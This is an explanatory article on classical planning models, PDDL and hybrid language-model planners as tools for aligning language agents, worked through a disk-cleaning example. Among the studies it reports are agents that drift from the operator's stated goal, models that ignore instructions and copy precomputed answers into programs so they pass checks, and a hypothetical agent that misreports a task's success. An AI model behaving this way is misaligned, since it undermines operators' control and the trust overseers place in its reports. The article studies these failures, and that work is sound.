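# Formal planning models and the alignment of language agents

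## What a planning model is and how a language agent differs

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with programs that work out in advance a sequence of actions leading from a given situation to a goal. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) traces the field to about 1966, when researchers wanted to make a wheeled robot autonomous. The robot, Shakey, moved between locations, blocked and unblocked doors, and pushed objects. Its problem-solving program, STRIPS, appeared in 1971 at the Stanford Research Institute. STRIPS used a description of what each action required and changed, and planning researchers still write their tasks in a simplified form of that description.

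Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their users want. A planning model is a written description of what an agent can do, what follows from each action, and which goal the agent is to reach. Planning is relevant to alignment because a program can use such a model to compute which goal an agent is pursuing, where the agent's behavior will differ from what a user expects, and why one plan was chosen over another. However, many current AI agents are language agents, which are large language models that pursue a task by choosing actions, such as tool calls, over many steps. They usually act without a written model, and researchers disagree about how much planning methods still apply to them.

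### The parts of a planning model

A planning model is an explicit description of a task. In *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning*, Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso (2026) write it as a tuple ⟨F, A, I, G⟩. F is a set of fluents, which are facts about the world that the actions in A can make true or false. A state is the set of fluents that are true at one moment, and any fluent outside the set counts as false, so a model with n fluents has 2ⁿ possible states. I is the initial state. G, the goal, is also a set of fluents, and every state that contains all of G counts as success. The goal puts no condition on the fluents it leaves out, which matters for alignment.

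A is the set of actions. Each action a has preconditions pre(a), add effects add(a), delete effects del(a) and a cost c(a). The agent can take the action in a state s only if s contains all the preconditions. The action then produces the new state

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

that is, the old state without the deleted fluents and with the added ones. Everything the action does not mention stays as it was. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action is possible in the state that the previous one left behind, and which ends in a state containing G. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. A plan is optimal if no other plan for the same task costs less.

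Suppose a user tells a maintenance agent to free disk space on a server full of old logs. Three fluents describe the situation: mounted (the archive drive is attached), archived (a copy of the logs exists elsewhere) and space_free. All three are false at the start, so the initial state I is the empty set. The goal as the user stated it is {space_free}. The agent has four actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Add effects | Cost |
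|---|---|---|---|
| mount_archive | none | mounted | 1 |
| copy_logs | mounted | archived | 1 |
| copy_to_bucket | none | archived | 3 |
| delete_logs | none | space_free | 1 |

The bucket is remote storage that the agent can reach without mounting anything, but using it costs more. None of the four actions has a delete effect. An action that detached the drive would have one, because it would make mounted false again.

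The standard language for writing such models is the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, which dates from the first International Planning Competition in 1998. A PDDL description has two parts. The domain file lists the kinds of facts and the actions, and the task file gives the concrete objects, the initial state and the goal, so that one domain can serve many tasks. In PDDL, copy_logs looks like this:

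```
(:action copy_logs
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (mounted)
  :effect (and (archived)
               (increase (total-cost) 1)))
```

The last line adds the action's cost to a running total, using a later extension of the language that supports numbers. The parameter list is empty because the example is so small. In realistic domains, an action is a template with slots for objects, and the number of concrete actions grows quickly. Aiello and Georgievski calculate that a single "load" action has 45 million instances when there are 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations to choose from.

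A classical planner searches a planning model for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In its simplest form, it starts from the initial state, lists the actions whose preconditions hold, tries one, computes the resulting state, and repeats this until the goal is true. Some planners accept any valid plan (satisficing planning), while others guarantee an optimal one. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. This worst-case result is a poor guide to the difficulty of typical tasks, and researchers also judge planners by their performance on benchmarks.

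Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. A validator is a program that executes a plan step by step in a planning model and reports whether every step is allowed and the goal is reached. The usual validator for PDDL is VAL. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) ran VAL on every plan that a language model produced and discarded the plans that failed.

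### One instruction, two models

For the goal {space_free}, the agent's optimal plan is delete_logs alone. This action needs no preparation and reaches the goal in one step at a cost of 1. Every action costs at least 1, so no plan that reaches the goal can have a lower cost.

The user expects something else. The user's model is what they believe about the agent's abilities, the situation and the effects of actions. Their one mistake is thinking that delete_logs works only after the logs have been copied to the archive. In PDDL, this mistake is an extra precondition, (archived), on delete_logs, and the two models are otherwise the same. The full goal is {space_free, archived}, because the user also wants the logs archived but did not say so.

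In the user's model, a validator would reject the agent's plan at its only step, because archived is false at the start. The lowest-cost plan in that model is mount_archive, copy_logs, delete_logs, with a cost of 3. It passes through the states {mounted} and {mounted, archived} and ends in {mounted, archived, space_free}. The alternative, copy_to_bucket followed by delete_logs, has a cost of 4.

The false belief also explains why the user left half the goal unsaid. In the user's model, no sequence of actions leads to a state where space_free is true and archived is false, so the user has no reason to add "and archive the logs first". In the agent's model, the same words permit a one-step plan that destroys the only copy. The agent planned correctly for the goal it received, and the user's instruction would have been sufficient if the belief behind it were true. The agent could also have done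 what the user wanted. In its model, as in the user's, the minimum cost of reaching the full goal is 3, and the plan the user had in mind achieves this.

### How a language agent differs

A language agent generally has no file like the maintenance agent's, where a person can look up what delete_logs requires. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, describe the common design as a language model in a loop with planning, memory, tools and control flow. A run of the agent alternates between observations, such as a tool's output or a user's message, and actions, such as a call to the model or to a tool. The language model takes the text so far and produces the text of the next action. If such an agent were given the disk-cleaning task, it might know about delete_logs only from one sentence in a tool description ("removes old log files to free space") and whatever it learned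 in training about logs, disks and administrators.

Upreti and colleagues list the components an agent's world model needs and compare how current agents represent them with how a written model would. They and others in this line of work have in mind a written model that both people and programs can read. Current agents have natural-language descriptions of their tools, whereas a written model would have preconditions and effects in PDDL. The agents' domain knowledge is implicit in the network's weights and partly unreliable. They reconstruct the user's intended goal at each call, whereas a written model would keep a goal specification. The components that current agents do have are scattered across prompts, weights, databases, tools and controller code, which makes them hard to inspect and update.

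A network nonetheless learns something about how actions change the world. This learned content, stored in its weights and activations, is its implicit world model. Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, give an example of how it can go wrong. An agent issues a command to open a door and predicts that the door is now open, but the door has stayed shut. Unless the agent checks, it keeps planning as if the door were open, tries to walk through, fails, and may still rely on the false prediction when choosing its next action. A planning model can also contain false statements, as the user's model of delete_logs shows, but these are lines of text that someone can find and delete.

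Most agents lack written planning models mainly because people have to build them by hand for each domain. The survey *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) lists this manual work and narrow applicability as the weaknesses of symbolic planning, and interpretability as its strength. Language models take instructions in ordinary language and draw on knowledge from their training data. The survey also describes a trend towards putting planning ability into the model's parameters through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The lack of a written model is therefore not a sign of poor planning. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 competition-style tasks and the best classical planner solved 234, though every task came with its PDDL files.

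The goal is also harder to locate in a language agent. In a planning model it is the set G. A language agent receives a goal in its prompt, but training has already shaped how it reads prompts and what it tends to do. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put language agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) told them to maximise profit, while messages during the run pressed them to cut emissions instead. Nearly all the models tested, most of them from 2025, kept to the goal for 30 steps. However, when several of them took over a run in which a weaker model had already strayed, they continued its course even though the system prompt still told them to maximise profit. In another test, the researchers replaced the goal in the system prompt with its opposite halfway through. Qwen3-235B and the standard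 version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once.

These results show that the prompt alone does not determine which goal an agent pursues. What happened earlier in the run also matters, and its effect differs between model families. The influence of training is harder to determine. Where a more explicit prompt reduced the drift, Menon and colleagues suggest that the agent may have been unsure what the goal was, or may have interpreted an ambiguous goal to suit preferences it already had. Such preferences would presumably come from training, but the experiments do not isolate them. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, conclude more generally that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to agentic systems.

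### Four tools and the questions they answer

Planning researchers have developed four procedures that bear on the gap between an agent and its user. In Ramírez and Geffner's version (2010, *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*), goal recognition infers from an agent's observed actions which of several candidate goals it is pursuing. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023, *Goal Alignment*) formulated goal alignment as a planning problem. It looks for the user's full goal, and a plan that achieves it, when the stated goal is incomplete because the user's model is wrong. Model reconciliation, introduced by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*), explains a plan by telling the user which differences between the agent's model and the user's make the plan look wrong. As Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021, *Contrastive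 Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*) define it, contrastive explanation shows why a plan was chosen over the user's preferred alternative by adding that alternative to the model as a constraint, planning again and comparing the results.

All four alter a planning model, run a planner on the altered version and check how the plan or its cost changes. Pozanco and colleagues use the term counterfactual reasoning for changing a planning task to get a different outcome, and they sort the methods by the component that changes: the fluents, the actions, the initial state or the goal. Such a change is a small edit to a file when the model is written down, but there is no equally simple edit for an agent whose model is in its weights. Most of the difficulty in transferring the tools stems from this difference.

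### What the tools take for granted

The procedures differ in detail, but they rely on the same assumptions: the written model is correct, the candidate goals are known, the agent is roughly rational, and the user's model is known.

Writing a correct model is hard. Classical planning assumes a finite number of states, a completely known initial state, actions with exactly one outcome, and a world that changes only when the agent acts. It has no explicit notion of time, and a plan either satisfies the goal or does not. Pozanco and colleagues consider this well suited to games and other domains with fixed rules. On a real server, however, a copy may stop halfway, or another program may fill the disk while the agent is cleaning it. Even the small example lacks a fluent that records whether the logs still exist. A validator checks a plan only against the model, so it would accept delete_logs,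 mount_archive, copy_logs as a plan for the full goal, although the logs would be gone before the agent tried to copy them. Adding a fourth fluent, which delete_logs removes and both copying actions require, would fix this. Without it, the model can be trusted only for plans that copy the logs before deleting them.

The candidate goals also have to be available in advance. Ramírez and Geffner take the set of possible goals as an input. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's formulation, the user supplies a plan, and the candidates are the fluents that the plan would make true if the user's model were right. In both cases, the true goal has to be expressible in the model's fluents. For the disk-cleaning task, the natural candidates are {space_free} and {space_free, archived}. If the user also wanted to prevent anyone outside the company from reading the archived logs, no combination of the three fluents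 would express that goal, so no computation over this model could find it.

Inferring anything from an agent's behaviour also requires that the behaviour be related to its goals in some regular way. An early method by Ramírez and Geffner excluded every goal for which the observed actions did not fit an optimal plan, so a single detour was enough to rule out the agent's true goal. Their later version assumes only that an agent is more likely to follow plans that are closer to optimal. Mechergui and Sreedharan apply the same idea to the user, whose suggested plan they treat as approximately optimal in the user's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues make a stronger assumption, that the user can compute optimal plans as well as the planner can.

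It is unclear how well a language agent meets even the weaker condition. Arghal and colleagues had the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid to a goal square. In one variant, the grid contained a key that opened nothing. The agent reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17%, and three quarters of its wasted moves were toward the key. An observer who considered "get the key" a possible goal could easily have attributed it to the agent, which had never been given that goal. Observers can make the opposite mistake when an agent fails, because an agent that never reaches a goal may be pursuing it but lack the ability to reach it.

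Finally, two of the four tools need the user's model. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that this model is not directly available and that a system would have to learn it, but their method assumes that it exists in PDDL, like the agent's. Mechergui and Sreedharan likewise assume access to it. Goal recognition does not need a user's model, although the observer must know the agent's actions and initial state. Krarup and colleagues do not need the user's model in writing either, but they assume that the user and the planner agree on the objects, the goal and, in essence, the actions and the initial state, and differ only in constraints, preferences and the measure of a good plan. The user in the disk-cleaning example does not fit that assumption, because they are wrong about a precondition of delete_logs. The agent could still plan again with copy_logs forced in and report that the result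 costs 3 where its own plan costs 1, but the user could not learn from that comparison alone which belief was false.

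## Combining a language model with a planner

A language agent rarely comes with the written model that planning tools need. One response is a hybrid system that divides the work between a language model and a symbolic program, such as a planner or validator. The language model handles ordinary language and supplies general knowledge, and the symbolic program does the part that must be exact. How designers divide the work determines what a user can safely conclude from the plan.

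### Three divisions of labour

In one arrangement, the language model writes the planning model and a classical planner solves it. Suppose the user of the maintenance agent now states the full goal: "Free some disk space, but archive the logs first." The language model translates this request and a description of the server into PDDL. The planner searches the model and returns the plan mount_archive, copy_logs, delete_logs, which the agent executes.

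LLM+P, a system from 2023, automated part of this translation. According to *LLMs as Planning Modelers* (Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise, 2025), it gave a language model example tasks from the same domain, and the model wrote the task file, which specifies the objects, initial state and goal. A person still had to supply the domain file, which defines the actions. NL2Plan, from 2024, produces both files from a short text through a fixed series of extraction steps.

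A sound planner returns only plans that are valid in the planning model it receives, and an optimal planner also returns a plan with the lowest possible cost in that model. However, the language model writes the planning model, and if it describes the server or the goal wrongly, a valid plan may still fail on the real server or achieve the wrong goal.

Kambhampati and colleagues proposed a different split in 2024, called LLM-Modulo. The language model proposes a plan, and a validator executes it in a planning model that must already exist. If a step fails, the validator returns the error and the language model proposes another plan. For the full goal, the language model might first propose copy_logs, delete_logs. The validator returns an error because copy_logs requires mounted, which is false at the start. The language model might then put mount_archive first. The loop ends when a plan passes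 or the attempts run out.

Any plan that passes is valid relative to the validator's model, however unreliable the language model is. The loop may still fail to find a plan when one exists, and any plan it does find may be wasteful. For example, a validator would accept mount_archive, copy_to_bucket, delete_logs at a cost of 5, although this plan never uses the drive it attaches and the lowest-cost plan has a cost of 3.

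*A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning* (Mendez-Mendez, 2025) tested the loop on robots, which need exact positions as well as a sequence of actions. The study compared 16 planners, each with a language model replacing some component of an engineered system, over 13,750 runs of up to 300 seconds. The versions with a language model solved fewer problems than the engineered systems and took longer. In 129 of 132 comparisons, versions that answered immediately did at least as well as versions that reasoned at length. Many quick guesses can work better than a few careful ones when a reliable program checks every proposal. The language models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, all built for speed, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models.

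In the remaining arrangement, the language model plans alone. It reads a description of the task and writes the actions, with no guarantee that they are possible or that they reach the goal. Most language agents work this way. If a formal planning model of the task exists, someone can still check the finished plan against it, as Corrêa and colleagues did. A plan that passes has the same guarantee as one from LLM-Modulo, but the language model gets no second attempt if its plan fails.

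### How a generated model goes wrong

Some mistakes in a generated model are easy to catch. If the language model forgets a closing parenthesis or writes mountd for mounted, a parser rejects the file before any planning starts. Other mistakes leave a perfectly legal file. Suppose the language model leaves out one line of copy_logs, the precondition that the archive drive must be attached:

```
(:action copy_logs
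  :parameters ()
  :effect (and (archived)
               (increase (total-cost) 1)))
```

PDDL allows actions without preconditions, so the parser accepts this. For the full goal, {space_free, archived}, the planner can return the plan copy_logs, delete_logs with a cost of 2, when the true minimum is 3. A validator that uses the same file accepts the plan. On the real server the drive is not attached, so the copy fails. The agent then either stops, leaving the user with a full disk, or continues and deletes the only copy of the logs.

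Leaving out an effect can do less damage. If copy_logs lacks the line that makes archived true, the action is useless, and the planner switches to the plan copy_to_bucket, delete_logs. This plan works on the real server and costs 4. If the same line is also missing from copy_to_bucket, no plan reaches the goal. The planner reports this, which gives someone a reason to look at the file.

This difference holds in any model where, as here, preconditions and goals only require fluents to be true. Omitting a precondition or a delete effect keeps every old plan valid and may allow new plans that fail in reality, while omitting an add effect can only remove plans. Checking whether the planner finds a plan can therefore reveal a missing add effect, but it can never reveal a missing precondition or delete effect in a task that has a solution. For example, the fourth fluent suggested earlier for the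 disk-cleaning model, which records whether the logs still exist, needs a delete effect on delete_logs to make it false. If the language model omits this effect, the planner can again delete the logs first and copy them afterwards.

The translation can also leave out a line of the goal. If the language model translates the user's request as {space_free}, the planner returns delete_logs alone, even though this time the user mentioned the archive. Current models make few such mistakes in a familiar domain. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, had six models translate goals that video game testers had written informally. All six got more than 92% right, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 96%. The remaining errors came from ambiguous wording and from goals that the domain could not express well. The planner would pursue a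 mistranslated goal as reliably as a correct one.

Tantakoun and colleagues warn that the usual practice of generating a single domain file may miss constraints that the user takes for granted. They recommend generating several candidates and refining them. For the disk-cleaning task, a second candidate that included the precondition on copy_logs would lead to a different plan, and comparing the two plans would help locate the missing constraint. However, candidates from the same language model may all omit the same constraint.

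### Testing and repairing generated models

Recent systems use programs to test the language model's files and have the model revise them based on the results. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates one action at a time. A rule-based program checks for syntax errors, such as undefined types or a missing parameter, and a language model checks for inconsistencies, such as two names for the same fact. The system then assembles the domain file and runs two classical planners on a sample task. If both fail, two language-model agents interpret the planners' error reports and debate what to change, and another agent combines their suggestions into instructions for the next version. Each stage allows up to three rounds.

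Liu and colleagues tested the system on ten competition domains with ten tasks each. With DeepSeek-v4-flash, it solved 95% of the tasks on average, compared with 53% when the same model wrote the domain file in a single pass. With GPT-5-mini, the figures were 93% and 71%. The hardest domain, Barman, has the most preconditions and effects. The system solved 47% of the Barman tasks with DeepSeek-v4-flash and 33% with GPT-5-mini, while no other method solved any.

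In this study, "solved" means that a planner found a plan in the generated model. The repair loop also stops as soon as one planner finds a plan for the sample task. Neither test can reveal a missing precondition. Liu and colleagues separately measured how many of the true preconditions and effects the generated models contained. In the Movie domain, the planner solved every task even though the models contained only 85% of the true effects. Across all domains, the averages were 97% or more for both preconditions and effects, but in the disk-cleaning example, a single missing line can destroy the logs.

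A stricter test runs the plan in the real task. For *PDDLCoder*, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) built an executable environment for each of 23 domains and hid its rules from the system that writes the planning model. The system receives a short description that names the actions but not their preconditions or effects. A language model then has up to 50 steps to create and edit PDDL files, run a planner and call a plan critic. The editing tool rejects any change that introduces a syntax error, and the planner returns either a plan or the reasons for the failure. The plan critic is a second language model that checks the plan against the original description for steps that break a stated or implied rule.

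The critic is not given the PDDL, so mistakes in the file cannot directly affect its output. In one of the domains, a robot arm sorts coloured rings onto pegs, and the generated PDDL models often lack the precondition that would stop the arm from taking a ring from underneath another. The parser and the planner cannot detect this omission, but a language model with knowledge of how stacked rings behave can find the impossible step in the plan.

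The next table gives the outcomes on 106 test tasks, all with DeepSeek v4 Flash as the language model.

| System | Invalid PDDL | No plan found | Plan fails in the real task | Plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 (89.6%) |
| PDDLCoder without the plan critic | 3 | 2 | 28 | 73 (68.9%) |
| NL2Plan, adapted | 34 | 5 | 19 | 48 (45.3%) |
| Language model planning alone | – | – | 27 | 79 (74.5%) |

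Adding a planner does not always improve results. NL2Plan did worse than the same language model planning alone, mainly because a third of NL2Plan's files were not valid PDDL, and its fixed sequence of steps left it little chance to correct them. PDDLCoder's advantage came from repeated testing. It also performed well on large tasks, whereas the language model planning alone solved none with more than 100 objects.

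Plans that fail in the real task matter most for safety, because they come with a planner's guarantee that does not hold there. Of the 104 plans that PDDLCoder produced, 9 failed this way. Without the critic, 28 of 101 did. With the smaller model Gemma 4 31B, 31 of 96 failed even with the critic, because Gemma often failed to detect errors in a plan. A few of these failures may instead have occurred when a language model converted the plans into the environment's format, a conversion that worked for 98.1% of plans known to be correct. Laule and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

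Sometimes the hard part is describing the situation. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini et al., 2026) tested language models on puzzles in which a player pushes one box along a straight corridor to a goal. When the models planned alone, their performance fell consistently once the solution needed more than 25 moves. Monti and colleagues suggest that the models lose count. If the chance of an error at each step is p, the chance of success over ℓ steps is roughly (1 − p)^ℓ. For p = 1%, that is 78% at 25 steps and 37% at 100.

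They then gave the models access to a planner. A person had written the domain file, so the language model only had to write the task file. (Monti and colleagues call this setup "LLM-modulo", although the language model writes part of the planning model instead of proposing plans.) The improvement was modest, probably because the language model still had to count the squares to describe the corridor, and a planner solves whatever corridor the file describes, even if the count is wrong.

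The planner's guarantee can also be empty because the language model has already solved the problem. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 attempts by three reasoning models to translate scheduling tasks, logic puzzles and block-stacking tasks into programs. The prompt told the models to leave the solving to the program, but in 85% of cases the model began to work out the solution in its reasoning text, and it often reached a complete answer. Usually this effort was merely wasted, because the program computed the answer again. However, 9% of the programs that ran copied some or all of the answer from the reasoning, and 47 programs simply printed it.

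A program that prints the answer from the language model's reasoning passes a test whenever that answer is right. When the answer was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed it were correct, compared with 32% of the 84 programs that searched for a solution. The problem was smaller in PDDL than in Python, presumably because a PDDL file states the task and cannot prescribe the search. Telling the models more firmly not to solve the task reduced the problem by only a quarter. Replacing the values in the task with placeholders, which the program filled in when it ran, reduced it by 97% without lowering accuracy.

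### Whether the planner is still needed

The case for hybrid systems originally rested on the failures of language models that planned alone. PlanBench, a benchmark that Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023, used a validator to check plans written by language models. Its best-known domain is Blocksworld, in which an agent stacks blocks into given towers. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the plans often looked plausible but failed validation. The tasks were small, with at most five blocks and optimal plans of at most 16 steps.

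Failures were especially common on obfuscated tasks, in which meaningless strings replace the names of actions and objects. Obfuscation does not change the structure of a task, so it does not affect a classical planner. A solver that starts failing when "stack" is replaced with a random string was probably relying on training text about stacking.

Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that language models cannot plan but can help with planning. On their view, a language model produces likely text and does not do the search that planning requires. Asking it to check its own work does not solve this problem. In experiments by the same group, self-criticism made plans worse, while feedback from a sound validator made them better. The language model should therefore supply ideas and knowledge, and an external program should ensure that the plans are correct.

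Corrêa and colleagues challenged the first half of this conclusion in 2026. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, some with up to 477 blocks. Each language model received the PDDL files and had one attempt, without tools. Each classical planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

| Solver | Standard tasks solved | Obfuscated tasks solved |
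|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| LAMA (common baseline planner) | 204 | 204 |

Results differed widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 tasks about preparing sandwiches for children with allergies, compared with 23 for Scorpion Maidu. In the Rovers domain, where planetary rovers collect samples and send back data, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Using the best of the three classical planners for each domain, chosen in hindsight, would have solved 253 tasks in total, slightly more than Gemini's 245. The results show that the best language models are now about as good as the best planners at finding some valid plan.

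The obfuscated tasks test whether this ability depends on familiar words. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks when they were obfuscated, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6% fewer. Gemini's reasoning text showed that it recognised four of the eight original domains from their structure, for instance identifying a puzzle about pushing boxes as Sokoban. Memory of similar tasks might have helped it there. But Gemini solved seven fewer tasks in those four domains and seven fewer in the other four, which suggests that recognition explains little of its success.

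Names still matter for other models. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed a growing share of the predicates in Blocksworld tasks while keeping the optimal plans the same. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40.0% when every name was replaced. The language model never declined to answer, so a user would have seen a confident plan each time. An agent at a company whose tools have unusual internal names may face a mild version of the same problem.

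Corrêa and colleagues gave the models a complete formal description, which language agents normally lack. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues described 50 tasks in ordinary language and hid the PDDL from the models, using it for checking. They tested four models from two families, including the older Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, with six prompting methods and three agent designs. The best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote a complete plan in advance. When agents had to act step by step through tools, the best result was 40%.

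Acting step by step should not have been harder than planning in advance, because an agent could ask for the full description, write a complete plan, and then execute it. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that this strategy does at least as well as planning in advance if the agent has enough calls. Instead, the agents changed the state far more often than they inspected it, and most failed runs ended with an action whose preconditions did not hold. In the disk-cleaning task, this would mean running copy_logs without checking whether the drive is attached.

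The dispute combines two questions: whether a planner has to find the plan, and whether a program has to check it. The results of Corrêa and colleagues show that a planner is not needed to find the plan when the task has a complete written model and any valid plan will do. Later models will probably do better still, given the improvement from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kambhampati and colleagues' argument for an external validator still holds, however, because Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 standard tasks, and GPT-5 produced one valid plan with 1,729 steps, too long for anyone to check by reading.

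### What planners still provide

Classical planners can also guarantee that a plan is optimal. An algorithm such as A* always continues from the state with the lowest sum of the cost so far and the estimated remaining cost. If the estimate is admissible, meaning that it is never too high, A* returns an optimal plan. Language models have no comparable guarantee. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 frequently found optimal Blocksworld plans. However, knowing which of its plans were optimal requires the true minimum cost from another source.

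The guarantee can still hold when a language model contributes to the search. In *LeanPlan* (2026), a language model writes the function that estimates the remaining cost, and a proof shows that the estimate is admissible, so there is no need to trust the language model.

Planners can also prove that no plan exists. In the user's model of the disk-cleaning task, only six states are reachable from the start, and none of them has space_free true and archived false. By checking all six, a planner proves that the agent cannot free the space without archiving the logs, provided the user's beliefs are right. The same method can prove that no plan violates a safety rule added to the model.

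Language models are much weaker at recognising unsolvable tasks. The agents and planners that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested recognised them in fewer than 10% of episodes. In an earlier test by Valmeekam and colleagues, the reasoning model o1-preview identified 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld tasks. The robot planners in Mendez-Mendez's experiments often made the opposite mistake and declared a solvable problem impossible. An agent that cannot recognise an impossible goal may keep trying actions until one does damage.

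Planners also need less computation than language models, though the advantage is less clear in a hybrid system. The classical planners in Corrêa and colleagues' comparison ran on a single processor core and typically needed seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 requires more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. But a planner needs a planning model, and generating one can take far more computation than having the language model plan directly. PDDLCoder used about 173,000 input tokens per task on average, compared with about 2,500 for the language model planning alone. The extra computation is easier to justify when many tasks share one domain file, as in the system by Liu and colleagues.

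A designer could save money by sending easy tasks to the language model and hard ones to the planner. Debnath and colleagues found that a standard planning heuristic predicts the length of the optimal plan very well, with an average rank correlation of 0.93. The heuristic does not predict how well a particular language model will handle unfamiliar names, so the designer would also have to measure how often that model succeeds.

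For alignment, the most important advantage may be that people can inspect the model. The file is short, so an administrator who knows the server could find the missing precondition of copy_logs before the agent runs. The planner can also reproduce a plan from the same file, or show how the plan changes after a correction, which hybrid explanation systems use to answer users' questions. None of this is possible with a bare list of actions from a language model. However, inspection requires a reader who knows the domain well enough to notice what is missing.

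### PDDL plans for web agents

Some of the benefit of PDDL may come from the notation alone. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) studied agents that carry out tasks on live websites, such as finding a shop's opening hours. A language model, mainly GPT-5-nano, first writes a high-level plan, either in ordinary language or as a list of PDDL actions such as (filter_by_price "low"). The model then tries to carry out each step by clicking, typing and following links. The researchers compared the plans with human reference plans for 104 tasks.

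| Measure | Ordinary language | PDDL | Human plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan steps that match a human step | 70.6% | 84.6% | – |
| Human steps missing from the plan | 4.2% | 2.2% | – |
| Average number of plan steps | 5.5 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Average number of actions on the website | 11.9 | 8.9 | 7.1 |

The PDDL plans were shorter and closer to what people would do. Plans in ordinary language tended to include unnecessary steps and guesses about pages the agent had not yet seen. The PDDL plans were also easier to carry out, almost as easy as the human ones.

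In this experiment, the language model wrote the plan itself, without a classical planner. It then wrote a domain file for that plan, and was instructed to make sure that each action's preconditions held when the action was taken. A validator would accept nearly any plan against a file written to fit it, so the PDDL provided no independent check. The study supports the narrower conclusion that a formal notation leads a language model to write more concise plans.

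Even with better plans, the models failed most tasks. GPT-5-nano completed 36.4% of the tasks with the human plans, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse. About a third of GPT-5-nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and about a third of the web addresses it tried to open directly did not exist. One round of replanning after a failure raised the success rate substantially. A language model judged whether each task succeeded. It agreed with the researchers in 43 of the 50 cases they checked by hand, so small differences in these figures mean little.

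The same gap between plan and execution appears when a formal planner produces the plan. In *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, Daneshi, Patra and colleagues used a classical planner to arrange a trip and passed each step, such as booking a flight or a hotel, to a language agent. The planning model left out details that the agents discovered only while booking, such as exact times and prices. An agent could therefore book a flight successfully but still break the overall plan, for example because the flight arrived too late for the next step.

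Their system checks the situation after every booking. When it finds a conflict, a language model updates the PDDL state and the planner plans again. Daneshi and colleagues point out that the agents reporting on the state of the world can also be wrong. In the disk-cleaning task, an agent might report that the copy succeeded when it had stopped halfway. From that report, the planner would correctly derive that the next step was to delete the logs.

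## Checking a plan for harm before it runs

If the goal is {space_free}, a validator accepts a plan that deletes the only copy of the logs, because nothing in the planning model marks that outcome as bad. To catch such a plan before the agent runs it, someone has to specify in the model which outcomes are harmful.

### A danger as a conditional effect

A conditional effect of an action occurs only if a stated condition holds when the agent takes the action, whereas an ordinary effect always occurs. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, use conditional effects to describe harm. They add a danger counter, d, to the planning model. Each dangerous action a has a condition c_a and an increment δ_a, and taking the action raises d by δ_a only if c_a holds at that moment. A plan is safe if it reaches the goal and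 d ends no higher than a set limit. In their benchmark, d starts at zero and the limit is also zero, so a single triggered danger makes a plan unsafe.

In the disk-cleaning task, delete_logs is dangerous unless archived holds. In PDDL, the rule takes two lines:

```
(:action delete_logs
  :parameters ()
  :effect (and (space_free)
               (when (not (archived))
                     (increase (danger) 1))
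               (increase (total-cost) 1)))
```

The table applies the rule to three plans for the stated goal {space_free}.

| Plan | archived at the deletion | Final counter | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delete_logs | false | 1 | unsafe | passes |
| mount_archive, copy_logs, delete_logs | true | 0 | safe | passes |
| delete_logs, mount_archive, copy_logs | false | 1 | unsafe | passes |

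The counter excludes the last plan because its value depends on what was true when the agent deleted the logs. Adding `archived` to the goal would not exclude that plan.

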